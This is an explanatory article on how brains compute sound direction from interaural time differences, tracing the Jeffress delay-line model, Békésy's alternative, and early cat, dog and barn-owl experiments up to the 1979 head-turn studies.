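# The Jeffress model, the barn owl and whether a theory in advance speeds the discovery of brain circuits

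## How the time between two ears reveals direction

Sound localization is the ability to tell where a sound comes from. In vision, light from different places falls on different parts of the retina, so the position of an image on the retina indicates direction. The inner ear instead sorts sound by frequency, wherever it comes from, and the brain has to work out the direction afterwards. In the horizontal plane, it does so mostly by comparing the two ears. A sound on the right reaches the right ear a little earlier than the left, and is often a little louder there. The difference in arrival time is called the interaural time difference (ITD), and the difference in intensity is called the interaural level difference (ILD).

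In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit of nerve cells that could convert the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears (the ITD) into a direction. Some forty years later biologists traced a circuit much like it in the barn owl, and from 2001 evidence mounted that mammals convert ITDs differently. Carr and MacLeod (2010) remark in *Microseconds Matter* that neurobiologists do not often manage to "generate such explicit hypotheses about neural coding". Because Jeffress's proposal was so explicit, it is a good case for asking whether stating a theory in advance shortens the search for the cells involved.

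### Two cues for two ranges of frequency

Level differences arise because the head blocks high-frequency sound more than low-frequency sound. A wave bends round an obstacle much smaller than its wavelength. A tone of 200 Hz (200 cycles per second) has a wavelength of about 1.7 metres, so it reaches the far ear almost undiminished. At 10 kHz (10,000 Hz) the wavelength is 3.4 centimetres, and the head casts an acoustic shadow. In people the level difference can pass 30 decibels near 11 kHz but stays well below 10 decibels near 700 Hz, according to Auditory Neuroscience's *Acoustic cues for sound location*. A smaller head casts a shadow only at shorter wavelengths, and so at higher frequencies. Heffner and Heffner (2016), in *The Evolution of Mammalian Sound Localization*, compared 69 species of mammal and found that those with smaller heads tend to hear higher frequencies (a correlation of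 −0.79 between head size and the upper limit of hearing). They argue that mammals evolved high-frequency hearing mainly to localize sound.

Time differences, by contrast, exist at every frequency but become ambiguous in a steady pure tone as its frequency rises. A 1000 Hz tone repeats every 1000 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second). If it reaches the right ear 600 µs before the left, each peak at the left ear comes 600 µs after one peak at the right ear and 400 µs before the next. The ongoing wave is therefore the same as if the left ear led by 400 µs, and listeners tend to hear this shorter lead, which places the sound on the wrong side. Hartmann and Macaulay (2014), in *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences*, calculate that for an adult human head and a source directly to one side, this ambiguity starts at only 655 Hz.

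People lose the cue altogether not far above that. In *Human interaural time difference thresholds for sine tones*, Brughera, Dunai and Hartmann (2013) tested four listeners and found them most sensitive between 700 and 1000 Hz, with a steep decline above. Hartmann and Macaulay report that none of the four could detect an ITD of any size at 1450 Hz. So people locate pure tones by ITDs at low frequencies and by ILDs at high ones. Textbooks call this the duplex theory and trace it to the physicist Lord Rayleigh, who wrote on the subject in the first decade of the twentieth century. The division is less strict for clicks, noise and speech, because their many frequencies and abrupt changes give the ears more to match than one repeating wave does.

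The Mongolian gerbil, a small rodent with unusually good low-frequency hearing, shows the same pattern. Tolnai, Beutelmann and Klump (2017), in *Exploring binaural hearing in gerbils (Meriones unguiculatus) using virtual headphones*, trained six gerbils to run to the left or right arm of a Y-shaped platform according to where a tone seemed to come from. Two loudspeakers played sounds that cancelled each other at the unwanted ear, so the team could set the ITD and the ILD separately, as if the animals wore headphones. ITDs were the main cue below 2 kHz. The gerbils also responded reliably to ILDs at 2 kHz and above, but the team did not test ILDs at lower frequencies. When the team raised the ITD beyond what a gerbil's head can produce, the animals' choices switched from one side to the other and back, as expected if they were matching the phase of a repeating wave.

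### How head size sets the range

The size of an ITD follows from simple geometry. Suppose a source is far enough away for its wavefronts to arrive flat, at an angle θ from straight ahead. If the ears are a distance d apart, the wave has to travel an extra d × sin θ to reach the far one. Dividing by the speed of sound, v, gives the delay:

ITD = (d / v) × sin θ

Hartmann and Macaulay use a typical human head radius of 8.75 cm, which puts the ears 17.5 cm apart, and a speed of sound of 344 metres per second. At 90 degrees the sine is 1, so the ITD is 0.175 / 344 seconds, or 509 µs. At 30 degrees the sine is one half, so the ITD is 254 µs.

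*Sound Localization and Use of Binaural Cues by the Gerbil (Meriones unguiculatus)* (Heffner and Heffner, 1988) gives the distance between a gerbil's ears as 30 mm, measured around the head. On a round head that is half the circumference, so the straight-line distance is 2 × 30 / π, or about 19 mm. The same formula gives time differences of 56 µs at 90 degrees and 28 µs at 30 degrees.

These figures are too small, most obviously because the formula uses a straight path through the skull. A better estimate follows the surface of the head. For a sphere of radius a, the wave travels an extra a × sin θ in the open air and then an arc of length a × θ around the head (with θ in radians), which gives a delay of (a / v) × (θ + sin θ). This formula is named after the psychologist Robert Woodworth and is accurate only at high frequencies. Long waves scatter off a sphere in a more complicated way, and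 at low frequencies the exact solution approaches (3a / v) × sin θ, which is 1.5 times the straight-line value.

| Method (ITD in µs) | Human, 30° | Human, 90° | Gerbil, 30° | Gerbil, 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the head | 254 | 509 | 28 | 56 |
| Around a sphere, high frequencies | 260 | 654 | 28 | 71 |
| Around a sphere, low frequencies | 382 | 763 | 42 | 83 |

Real heads are not spheres either. They have noses and external ears, and human ears sit somewhat behind the widest point. To get the true figure, researchers therefore measure it with small microphones placed at the ears. The set of ITDs that an animal's own head can produce is its physiological range. *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* lists measured values of about ±646 µs for people, ±400 µs for macaques and ±210 µs for ferrets. For the gerbil, Tolnai and colleagues use ±130 µs,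 which is more than 1.5 times the largest value in the table. External ears probably account for part of the excess. To match the low-frequency delays on a dummy human head, one researcher had to assume a radius of 9.3 cm instead of 8.75 cm, and tentatively attributed the difference to the ears.

Published ranges for the same species differ with the frequency and the method. Carr and MacLeod round the human figure to 600 µs and the gerbil's to 150 µs. Even a 20 µs difference between estimates matters, because a gerbil neuron that responds most strongly at 140 µs falls within the animal's range on their estimate but outside it on the lower one.

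Even with a correction for the head's shape, the formula leaves it unclear whether a sound comes from in front or behind. The sine of 30 degrees equals the sine of 150 degrees, so a source ahead and to the right produces the same ITD as one behind and to the right. An ITD also does not reveal the source's height. Mammals resolve both ambiguities with the folds of the external ear, which alter a sound's spectrum according to where it comes from.

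An animal's head size determines the range of ITDs available to it, but not all animals use them. Heffner and Heffner point out that Norway rats do not use ITDs at all. Gerbils do, although their heads are smaller.

### Microseconds from millisecond parts

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down a single long fibre, the axon. This signal, called an action potential or spike, is a brief pulse of voltage that is about the same size every time. Carr and MacLeod estimate that spikes travel at about 7 metres per second along one set of axons in the gerbil's brainstem. At that speed, an extra millimetre of axon delays a spike by about 140 µs, which is more than the largest ITD the gerbil meets in nature. The axon ends at a synapse with the next neuron, where the spike releases a chemical that acts on the receiving cell. Excitation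 moves that cell's voltage towards the threshold for firing its own spike, and inhibition opposes this change. The cell fires when enough excitation arrives close together in time.

Neurons seem too slow to measure the delay between the ears. *The natural history of sound localization in mammals* (Grothe and Pecka, 2014) gives figures for ordinary neurons of about 1 millisecond (1000 µs) for a spike and more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse, with a jitter of hundreds of microseconds from one occasion to the next. The longest delay a human head can produce is shorter than one spike, and the longest for a gerbil is about an eighth of a spike.

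People can detect time differences far smaller than the largest ones that occur between their ears. In *Identification of the Smallest Perceivable Interaural Time Differences*, Thavam (2018) varied seven features of the sound and the test procedure to find the conditions that produced the best performance. Listeners did best with noise containing frequencies from 20 to 1400 Hz. The published version, *Smallest perceivable interaural time differences* (2019), reports average thresholds, at 75 per cent correct, of 6.9 µs for nine trained listeners and 18.1 µs for 52 untrained ones. Sound travels 3.4 millimetres in 10 µs. On the spherical model, moving a sound by one degree near the midline changes the time difference by roughly 9 to 13 µs for a person, so the trained listeners could detect the equivalent of a shift of less than one degree. For a gerbil, the same movement changes the time difference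 by only 1 to 1.5 µs.

Comparing the length of a spike with the time difference between the ears somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a long spike can still begin at an exact moment. It is harder to keep that moment consistent, and then to have a cell that responds only when spikes from the two ears arrive close together. Neurons in the timing pathway have unusually fast synapses and membranes in which voltage decays quickly, and the brain can pool many spikes from many cells. But the ear must first convert the timing of the sound into the timing of spikes.

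The cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear, contains a membrane that vibrates most at one end for high frequencies and at the other for low ones. Sensory cells along the membrane excite the fibres of the auditory nerve, so each fibre responds best to a narrow band of frequencies. Because of this frequency tuning, each fibre receives something close to a pure tone even when the sound is a burst of noise. The ITD is therefore ambiguous within every frequency channel, because the wave repeats.

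Within its frequency band, a fibre tends to fire at a fixed point in the cycle of the wave, such as near the peak, which is called phase locking. The fibre can skip cycles, and others can fill the gaps, but the timing of each spike still reflects the timing of the sound. Phase locking fails at high frequencies. In *The upper frequency limit for the use of phase locking*, a collection of expert opinions, Shihab Shamma puts the limit at 3 to 4 kHz in the auditory nerves of cats, guinea pigs, ferrets and gerbils, and notes that some owl recordings suggest higher frequencies. Nobody has the direct recordings from the human auditory nerve needed to settle the limit for people.

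The gerbil shows that this neural limit can matter more than the acoustic one. Heffner and Heffner calculated that its head is small enough for phase to stay unambiguous up to 12 kHz when the source is 30 degrees to the side. But their four gerbils had the most trouble locating sounds at 2.8 kHz, about where phase locking weakens in the mammals physiologists had recorded from by then. Neither cue seems to work well for them at that frequency.

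Phase locking also degrades with every stage the signal passes through. *Evolving perspectives on the sources of the frequency-following response* gives its upper limit as about 5000 Hz in the auditory nerve and 800 to 1000 Hz in the thalamus, the relay station below the cortex. If the brain compared the signals from the two ears at a late stage, little timing information would remain. Birds and mammals both make the comparison early, in the brainstem.

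### What a circuit computes, by what steps, and in what cells

A complete wiring diagram of that part of the brainstem would not by itself explain how an animal locates a sound. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at MIT, made the general point in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that physiologists had learned much about single neurons "but deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". That same year, he and his colleague Tomaso Poggio distinguished four levels of description in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Marr's book *Vision* (1982) popularized a version with three levels: what a system computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry out those steps.

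Marr used the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, to illustrate how different equipment can perform the same computation in different steps. A mathematician can define the transform without saying how to calculate it. A digital computer calculates it through a long series of additions and multiplications, while a laser with photographic plates produces the whole result at once.

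Two microphones can be used to find a direction in the same way, by measuring the delay between their recordings and converting it to an angle. An engineer could slide one recording along the other until the two match best, or measure the phase difference at each frequency and convert it to a time. Either procedure could run on a laptop or a purpose-built chip. An animal does the computation with particular neurons, axons and synapses, and only experiments can show which ones.

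Here, "computational theory" means an explicit account of both the computation and its steps, given before anyone knows the circuit, although Marr used the term for the computation alone. Experimenters can use such a theory to predict which signals should meet and what should vary from one cell to the next, and to decide what finding would count against it. The theory can also mislead them, because the animal may reach the same answer by steps that nobody has written down. For ITDs, physics and listening tests had largely settled what the brain computes before 1948, when Jeffress proposed the steps, nearly thirty years before Marr named the levels.

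Researchers still disagree about how much starting with a theory helps. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls a conviction from his earlier work on the fly's visual system that insights at higher levels "help to ask the right questions" at lower ones. He adds that theory without close contact with experiment is likely to be sterile. In a debate in *The Journal of Physiology*, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* defends the framework. Pillow (2024) argues the other side, citing discoveries that came from data and that no analysis of the problem had anticipated, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves.

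## Jeffress's proposal and its first tests, 1948 to 1970

Jeffress took a degree in physics before he turned to psychology. He published the five-page paper "A place theory of sound localization" in 1948, during or shortly after a year's leave from the University of Texas. He spent that year at the California Institute of Technology, organizing a symposium on how the brain produces behaviour. Jeffress could draw on the physics of the head and on tests with listeners, but not on recordings from the relevant cells, because nobody recorded from a single neuron sensitive to ITDs until 1966. The University of St Andrews' *Auditory Localization by ITD Analysis* describes the mechanism as "originally completely hypothetical".

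### Three parts and a place code

The circuit has three parts. An experiment can support one of them and leave the others untouched, so it helps to keep them separate.

One part of Jeffress's model is a phase-locked input from each ear. The spikes must preserve the timing of the sound wave so that later cells can compare it between the ears.

Another is a set of coincidence detectors, neurons that fire most when spikes from the two ears arrive together. Jeffress used the word "summation", as Joris and van der Heijden point out in *Early binaural hearing*, but the operation is closer to multiplication. Suppose a spike from either ear raises the cell's voltage by one unit, and the cell needs two units to fire. A single spike can't make it fire, and neither can two spikes far apart, because the effect of the first fades before the second arrives. The cell fires only when both spikes arrive at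 nearly the same moment, much as a product is zero if either factor is zero.

The remaining part of the model is an ordered set of delay lines. In the usual drawing, the detectors stand in a row. An axon from the left ear enters at the left end, an axon from the right ear enters at the right end, and each gives off a branch to every cell it passes. Spikes from the two ears therefore travel towards each other. If the sound comes from straight ahead, they enter the row at the same time and meet in the middle. If it comes from the right, the spike from the right ear enters first and gets further along the row, so the two meet nearer the left end.

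The "place" in Jeffress's title is this meeting point. In this place code, the position of the most active cell in the row indicates the direction, and a later stage of the brain only has to identify that cell. Each auditory nerve fibre carries a narrow band of frequencies, so the model needs more than one row. McAlpine and Grothe, in *Sound localization and delay lines*, list a full set of directions in every frequency band among the model's essential features.

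### Five cells and one source

Let a positive ITD mean that the sound reaches the right ear first. Let D_L and D_R be the times that spikes take to travel to a given cell from the left and right ears. If the sound reaches the right ear at time zero, the spike from that ear gets to the cell at time D_R. The spike from the left ear gets there at ITD + D_L. The two coincide when these times are equal, which gives the cell's best ITD:

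best ITD = D_R − D_L

A cell with a longer path from the right ear than from the left responds most strongly to sounds on the right, because the extra travel time offsets the sound's earlier arrival at that ear. Any travel time common to both paths cancels out, so the circuit can measure differences of microseconds even though spikes take milliseconds to reach it.

Real inputs are streams of spikes. If R(t) and L(t) are the firing rates of the inputs as they leave the two ears, an ideal detector multiplies the delayed versions, and its average output is

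C(τ) = average over time of R(t) × L(t + τ), where τ = D_R − D_L

C is the cross-correlation of the two signals, and τ is the cell's internal delay. An engineer can compute C by sliding one recording along the other and trying each shift in turn. In Jeffress's circuit, each cell handles one shift, so the row covers all of them at once.

Joris and van der Heijden point out that the same curve shows both how one cell's firing changes as an experimenter varies the ITD and how firing varies along a row of cells when the ITD stays the same. A physiologist with one electrode can measure the first directly, but can infer the second only by assuming that the other cells differ just in their internal delays.

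For a pure tone of frequency f, a simple choice for each input is a rate of 1 + cos(2πft), which peaks once per cycle and never falls below zero. The average product is then

C = 1 + ½ cos(2πf × (ITD − τ))

It ranges from 1.5, when the internal delay matches the ITD, down to 0.5, when the inputs are half a cycle apart.

This example has five cells, numbered from the left end of the row, and an impulse in each axon takes 125 µs to travel from one cell to the next. At the 7 metres per second that Carr and MacLeod estimate for one set of gerbil axons, an impulse covers about 0.9 millimetres in that time. A source 30 degrees to the right of a human listener gives an ITD of about 250 µs by the straight-line formula. The last three columns give each cell's output as a percentage of its maximum.

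| Cell | Delay from left ear (µs) | Delay from right ear (µs) | Best ITD (µs) | 500 Hz tone | 2000 Hz tone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | +500 | 90 | 33 | 62 |
| 2 | 125 | 375 | +250 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 90 | 33 | 62 |
| 4 | 375 | 125 | −250 | 67 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 | −500 | 43 | 33 | 38 |

At 500 Hz, cell 2 fires the most, but its neighbours fire only a tenth less. Their internal delays differ from the ITD by 250 µs, which is an eighth of a cycle at that frequency. At 2000 Hz the same 250 µs is half a cycle, so cell 2 fires much more than its neighbours. But cell 4, which represents a source on the left, fires as much as cell 2 because its internal delay is wrong by exactly one cycle. People cannot use the ITD of a tone that high, though barn owls can.

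A sound that contains both frequencies removes the tie, because only cell 2 responds strongly to both. The University of St Andrews makes the same point about broadband noise, where the responses add up at every frequency only at the correct place. Adding them requires another stage of cells, beyond the row of detectors, to collect signals across frequency bands.

### Békésy's earlier alternative

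In 1930, before Jeffress proposed his circuit, Georg von Békésy published a different theory in a German physics journal. Von Békésy was a Hungarian physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the cochlea. He proposed that the brain works out a sound's direction from the balance of activity between two populations of neurons, one favouring each side, so no single cell has to stand for a particular direction, such as 30 degrees to the right. Starting in 2001, physiologists revived a version of this idea as the hemispheric code.

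The formula for the five cells can illustrate this. If one population has a best ITD of +500 µs and the other −500 µs, a 500 Hz tone from straight ahead produces an output of 1.0 in both, so the difference is zero. At an ITD of +250 µs the outputs are 1.35 and 0.65, a difference of about 0.7. At +500 µs they are 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1.0. The first 250 µs changes the difference by about 0.7, and the next 250 µs by only about 0.3.

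Békésy used this kind of pattern to explain why people judge direction best near the midline. If many neurons change their activity as a sound source crosses the midline, small movements there should be easy to detect. Those neurons cannot fire at their maximum for a source straight ahead, because a response curve is flat at its peak. In Jeffress's model, by contrast, some cells must respond most to a source straight ahead.

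Good hearing near the midline does not settle the matter, however, because part of the advantage is geometrical. On the straight-line formula, a one-degree movement changes the ITD only half as much at 60 degrees to the side as straight ahead, so even a device equally sensitive to every ITD would judge angles better in front. According to Joris and van der Heijden, measured sensitivity to the ITD itself falls only modestly away from the midline. Jeffress's model can also explain a modest advantage if more of its cells have best ITDs near zero.

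Although the two theories propose different codes, both need timing information from each ear, and both could use coincidence detectors to produce sensitivity to ITDs. Finding a neuron that responds to ITDs is therefore no reason to prefer either theory. Békésy's theory, however, does not need a graded series of delays, and the brain would read the result differently. Interest in his theory continued after 1948. In *Variation on a theme of Bekesy*, van Bergeijk (1962) returned to it with a new model of how signals from the two ears interact.

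### What could prove Jeffress wrong

Jeffress's circuit is specific enough to yield at least four predictions that an experiment could contradict.

1. **A cell's best ITD should be the same at every frequency.** The difference between two axonal delays is a fixed time. A difference of 250 µs is an eighth of a cycle at 500 Hz and a quarter of a cycle at 1000 Hz. If a cell instead prefers an eighth of a cycle at both, its best ITD falls from 250 to 125 µs, and axons alone cannot explain that.
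2. **Best ITDs should spread across the physiological range in each frequency band.** For a gerbil, that means values between about −130 and +130 µs, counting both sides of the brain. If nearly all the cells in a band prefer the same delay, or delays that the animal's head cannot produce, most directions have no cell of their own.
3. **Axonal delays should be graded in space.** An anatomist who traces the axons should see the path from one ear get steadily longer along the row, or conduct more slowly. The path from the other ear should either change in the opposite direction or stay constant.
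4. **The nucleus should contain a map.** As an electrode moves along the row, the best ITD of the cells it meets should shift steadily from one value to the next.

These predictions test different parts of the theory. Best ITDs that change with frequency would count against axons as the only source of delay, but a place code could still work with delays from another source. A missing map would count against the wiring Jeffress proposed, but it would not rule out a place code, because scattered cells could still represent particular directions if their outputs went to the right destinations. The spread of best ITDs tests the place code most directly, because the brain cannot read a direction from the most active cell if the cells do not cover the range of directions.

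Even that prediction needs care, since some best ITDs outside the physiological range may be useful. Two sources, or one source and its echoes, can interfere at the ears and briefly create ITDs larger than the head alone allows. Joris and van der Heijden connect this to an effect that Ira Hirsh and J. C. R. Licklider each reported in 1948, the year of Jeffress's paper. Listeners wearing headphones try to hear a faint low tone in noise that is identical at both ears. Reversing the tone's polarity at one ear, so that its peaks there become troughs, lets listeners detect it at a level about 13 decibels lower. The mixture then contains fluctuating ITDs of up to half the tone's period, which for a 500 Hz tone is 1000 µs, well beyond what a human head produces.

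In 1956 Jeffress and two colleagues, H. C. Blodgett and W. A. Wilbanks, tested how people judge the side of a sound when the ITD is very large. Joris and van der Heijden cite the experiment as evidence that listeners still hear the sound off to one side when the ITD exceeds the limit set by the head. That suggests that the human brain has internal delays longer than it needs to locate a single source in a quiet place. It does not show what produces these delays or whether each has its own cell.

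### The first anatomy

Researchers looking for the wiring in mammals focused on the medial superior olive (MSO), one of a group of brainstem nuclei called the superior olivary complex. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had described its unusual cells by 1909, and W. A. Stotler drew attention to them again in 1953. Most neurons in the nucleus have two thick dendrites, one pointing towards the middle of the brain and the other towards the side. Later tracing studies showed that the outer dendrite receives excitation from the ear on the same side of the head, and the inner dendrite from the opposite ear.

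The cells have a plausible shape for a coincidence detector, because signals from the two ears come in on separate branches and meet at the cell body. The nucleus also has a convenient layout for a map. Joris and van der Heijden compare it to a book, a slab only a few cells thick. Preferred frequency changes from top to bottom, which leaves the front-to-back direction free for a gradient of best ITDs.

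Stotler's work made the MSO a good place to look, but a cell's shape is not enough to determine when its inputs arrive. Two opposed dendrites would fit Békésy's theory as well as Jeffress's. Testing the delay lines required tracing individual axons and measuring their branches, which researchers first did successfully in the barn owl in the 1980s.

In 1969 G. M. Clark described the synapses of the cat's MSO, and Joris and van der Heijden cite this work as early evidence that inhibitory endings cluster on the cell bodies. Jeffress's circuit did not include inhibition, and his mechanism does not need it. Inhibition is compatible with coincidence detection, but a cell's preferred ITD might then depend on more than the lengths of its input axons.

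### Recordings from cats and dogs

In 1966, Jerzy Rose and colleagues made the first recordings of single neurons sensitive to ITDs. They worked in the inferior colliculus of the cat, a midbrain nucleus that receives signals from the superior olivary complex. The colliculus gets its sensitivity to ITDs from earlier stages, so the recordings could not show how neurons first compare the signals from the two ears.

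Wernick and Starr (1968), in *Binaural Interaction in the Superior Olivary Complex of the Cat*, studied the earlier stage, the MSO, which they describe as the first nucleus in the classical ascending pathway to receive input from both ears. They played binaural beats, which are two tones of slightly different frequency, one to each ear. With 500 Hz in one ear and 501 Hz in the other, for example, the phase difference runs through a full cycle every second, so a single sound covers every possible ITD for that tone. They recorded field potentials, the combined voltage of many cells and synapses around the electrode. These recordings can show that signals from the two ears interact, but they can't separate cells that may have different best ITDs.

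The closest test of Jeffress's mechanism in this period came from single neurons in dogs. In *Response of binaural neurons of dog superior olivary complex to dichotic tonal stimuli*, Goldberg and Brown (1969) first measured when in a tone's cycle a neuron fired if only one ear heard the tone, for each ear in turn. The difference between the two phases gives the difference in delay between the paths from the two ears. If the neuron detects coincidences, that difference should predict the interaural time difference (ITD) at which it fires most when both ears hear the tone.

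Suppose a neuron responds to a 500 Hz tone at 0.300 of a cycle when the tone is in the left ear and at 0.425 when it is in the right. The path from the right ear is then slower by 0.125 of a cycle. One cycle lasts 2000 µs, so the lag is 250 µs, and the neuron should fire most when the sound reaches the right ear 250 µs before the left. Goldberg and Brown found that the phase difference between a neuron's one-ear responses agreed with the ITD that drove it best.

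The method works only because the neurons fire a little when just one ear hears a sound. A strict coincidence detector with one input per ear would not fire then, but these neurons receive several fibres from each side, and spikes from the same ear can coincide and push a neuron over its threshold.

Goldberg and Brown's paper is also the standard reference for vector strength, a measure of phase locking. To calculate it, draw each spike as an arrow of length 1 that points to its phase on a circle, and average the arrows. For N spikes with phases φ, the length of the average is

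vector strength = √[(sum of cos φ)² + (sum of sin φ)²] / N

Vector strength is 1 if every spike falls at the same phase and 0 if the spikes are spread evenly around the cycle, because the arrows then cancel. The smooth cosine inputs in the five-cell example have a vector strength of only 0.5. Joris and van der Heijden report values of up to about 0.9 for pure tones in the auditory nerve. Some of the bushy cells, which relay the signal from the nerve to the MSO, come close to 1 at frequencies up to almost 1000 Hz. Real detectors can therefore separate neighbouring ITDs more sharply than the table suggests.

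The dog recordings gave good but indirect support to coincidence detection. Joris and van der Heijden note that Goldberg and Brown compared a neuron's output under different conditions but never compared it with the neuron's input. Spikes do not show the smaller voltage changes that lead up to them. To see whether two inputs that are too weak on their own add up to a spike when they coincide, a physiologist has to record both the voltage changes and the spikes in the same cell. Researchers published such recordings from the MSO of a living animal only in the 2010s.

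The recordings provided even less evidence about delay lines. A lag of 250 µs could come from a longer axon, a slower one, a difference between the two cochleas or some property of the neuron itself, and each would give the same predicted best ITD. A match at a single frequency also cannot distinguish a fixed delay of 250 µs from a fixed shift of an eighth of a cycle. The agreement between one-ear and two-ear responses did not require the neurons to form a map, and some of the ITD-sensitive neurons in the dog were outside the MSO, the nucleus where a map seemed most likely.

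Goldberg and Brown's test did not rule out Békésy's theory either, because the neurons in two broad populations of coincidence detectors, one on each side of the brain, could each pass it. To choose between the theories, physiologists needed to compare the best ITDs of many neurons with the range of ITDs the animal's head could produce, and to know where in the nucleus each neuron lay.

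## From hunting in the dark to a map of auditory space in the owl, 1971 to 1983

Studies of the barn owl (*Tyto alba*) eventually provided the best ITDs of many neurons and the position of each neuron in the brain, both of which the mammalian recordings lacked. But the biologists who first brought the owl into the laboratory wanted to know how it catches mice at night.

### Strikes in total darkness

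Roger Payne is best known for his work on whales, which he took up in the mid-1960s. Before that, he earned a doctorate in animal behaviour at Cornell and studied hearing in bats, owls and moths (Connecticut Public, 2023). In 1958, he and W. H. Drury showed that a barn owl can catch a mouse by sound alone. Payne (1971) gave the full account in *Acoustic Location of Prey by Barn Owls Tyto Alba*.

Payne and Drury sealed a room of about 7.6 by 6 metres against light and checked it by leaving photographic film on the floor for an hour. They spread dry leaves on the floor, gave a hand-raised owl five weeks to get used to the room, and then released a live mouse in the dark. The owl did nothing for three nights, but on the fourth it caught the mouse at the first attempt. In each of the next 16 trials it struck at a mouse at least 3.7 metres away. It missed four times, never by more than 5 centimetres.

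The owl also struck a wad of paper that the experimenters dragged through the leaves. The paper did not smell of mouse and was no warmer than its surroundings, which ruled out smell and body heat. When they plugged one of the owl's ears with cotton, it flew in the right direction but landed about 45 centimetres short of the mouse. It caught the same mouse once they removed the plug.

To measure the owl's accuracy, Payne used a thread to pull a dead mouse with a leaf tied to it over bare sand. He let the thread go slack as the owl left its perch, so that the owl had to rely on what it had already heard. More than 200 strikes succeeded, but Payne left these out in case a stray rustle had guided the owl in flight, and calculated the error from five misses. The errors averaged 0.8 degrees horizontally and 0.5 degrees vertically. He could measure each landing only to within about 4 centimetres,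 which is roughly 0.4 degrees at a distance of 6 metres, so the famous figure of less than one degree is not much larger than its uncertainty. Payne called his figures crude. He also calculated how accurate an owl needs to be to hit a mouse with its spread talons and got similar angles, but suspected that the agreement was "more luck than truth".

Other trials used a small loudspeaker hidden under the leaves. With recorded rustling, the owl missed 23 times out of 44. When Payne removed all frequencies above 8.5 kHz, it missed all ten times, by larger angles. When he removed everything above 5 kHz, it refused to strike.

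Payne had started from the idea that the owl uses loudness. He placed a microphone where a dead owl's eardrum had been, moved a loudspeaker around the head, and took more than 5000 readings. Above 8.5 kHz each ear was sensitive to a narrow region of space, and the two regions differed because the flaps of skin in front of the ears sit at different heights. An owl could therefore face the mouse by turning its head until every frequency was as loud as possible in both ears.

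By 1971 Payne thought that timing probably helped as well. Neurons respond sooner to louder sounds, so a difference in level between the ears would add to the difference in arrival time. An owl that turned to face the sound would only have to detect whether there was a delay, not measure it, so Payne's proposal did not require Jeffress's graded set of delays.

### Konishi and the theory of human hearing

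Masakazu Konishi, a zoologist who also studied birdsong, repeated Payne's demonstration and then replaced the mouse with sounds he could control. *How the Owl Tracks Its Prey* (Konishi, 1973) describes how he trained three hand-reared owls to strike at loudspeakers in a dark, echo-free room. Six speakers lay beneath a floor of 100 padded plates, set out like a chessboard. Switches under the plates controlled a panel of lamps that showed where the owl had landed and how far it was from the target.

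Konishi used the duplex theory of human hearing to choose his test sounds. People make their largest errors when locating tones of about 2 to 4 kHz, which are too high for them to compare phase between their ears and too low for the head to cast a strong shadow. He doubted that the theory would apply unchanged to owls, but wrote that "it can suggest useful research strategies". If owls also used phase and the head's shadow, they should locate some band of frequencies poorly, and that band should be higher than in people because an owl's head is smaller.

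The owls showed no such band. They were most accurate between 6 and 9 kHz and worse at 3 and 10 kHz. Short beeps, whose abrupt starts and stops offer extra timing information, were no easier to locate than continuous tones. Konishi concluded that the owl did not seem to compare phase, at least not in the way people do.

Later work reversed that conclusion. According to McAlpine and Grothe, barn owls use ITDs at frequencies up to about 9 kHz. By Konishi's rule of thumb, phase becomes ambiguous once the ears are more than half a wavelength apart. Haresign and Moiseff (1988), in *Early Growth and Development of the Common Barn-Owl's Facial Ruff*, give the diameter of an adult's head as 45 millimetres, which puts this limit at about 3.8 kHz. But the rule describes the worst case, a source directly to one side. By the high-frequency formula for a sphere, the ITD for a head this size changes by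 about 2.3 µs per degree when the source is in front. It reaches half a cycle of a 7 kHz tone (71 µs) only when the source is about 32 degrees off centre, so within that angle the shorter of the possible leads is the true one.

His measure of error probably misled him too. He used the distance between the owl and the loudspeaker, which combined horizontal and vertical errors, and experiments in 1979 showed that only the vertical errors grew at low frequencies.

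Konishi had more success in testing Payne's theory. His owls accurately located noise that contained only frequencies between 6 and 8.5 kHz, although Payne's theory depended on higher ones. He also switched a sound from one loudspeaker to another while an owl was in flight. A 10-millisecond burst from the second speaker was enough to make the owl turn towards it. The burst ended before the owl could start to move its head, so it cannot have found the direction by trying different head positions until the sound was loudest.

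R. J. Pumphrey had proposed in 1948, the year of Jeffress's paper, that an owl with asymmetrical ears could locate a sound without moving its head by comparing the levels at its two ears in three or more frequency bands. A given level difference in one band could come from many positions, which together form a surface around the head. Because the ears are asymmetrical, the surfaces for different bands cross, and three of them can meet at a single point. Konishi wrote that a test of this idea had to exclude head movement and that he was already designing a way to measure hearing without flight.

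### Measuring the turn of the head

An owl's eyes hardly move, so it turns its whole head to look toward a sound. In 1979 Eric Knudsen, Gary Blasdel and Konishi published a method for measuring the owl's first head turn toward a sound. Floyd describes the set-up in *How the Common Barn-Owl (Tyto alba) Hunts in Darkness by Hearing*. The owl sat on a perch in a dark, echo-free chamber with a light coil of wire on its head. A surrounding magnetic field induced a voltage in the coil that varied with the direction of the head. A fixed loudspeaker first drew the owl's gaze to the front, and a second speaker then played the test sound. A computer moved the second speaker along a semicircular track, so the sound could come from almost any direction at the same distance.

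The owls erred by one to two degrees, both horizontally and vertically. This measurement was better than Payne's because it did not depend on how well an owl flies and did not leave out the successes. According to Knudsen, whom Floyd quotes, people do about as well as owls horizontally but three times worse vertically. Monkeys and cats are about four times worse horizontally, the only direction in which anyone had tested them.

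| Test | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|
| Payne: dead mouse on sand, five misses | 0.8° | 0.5° |
| Payne: recorded rustling, 23 misses in 44 trials | 2.9° | 2.5° |
| Payne: the same without frequencies above 8.5 kHz, ten misses in ten trials | 5.8° | 7.2° |
| Knudsen, Blasdel and Konishi: head turns | 1–2° | 1–2° |

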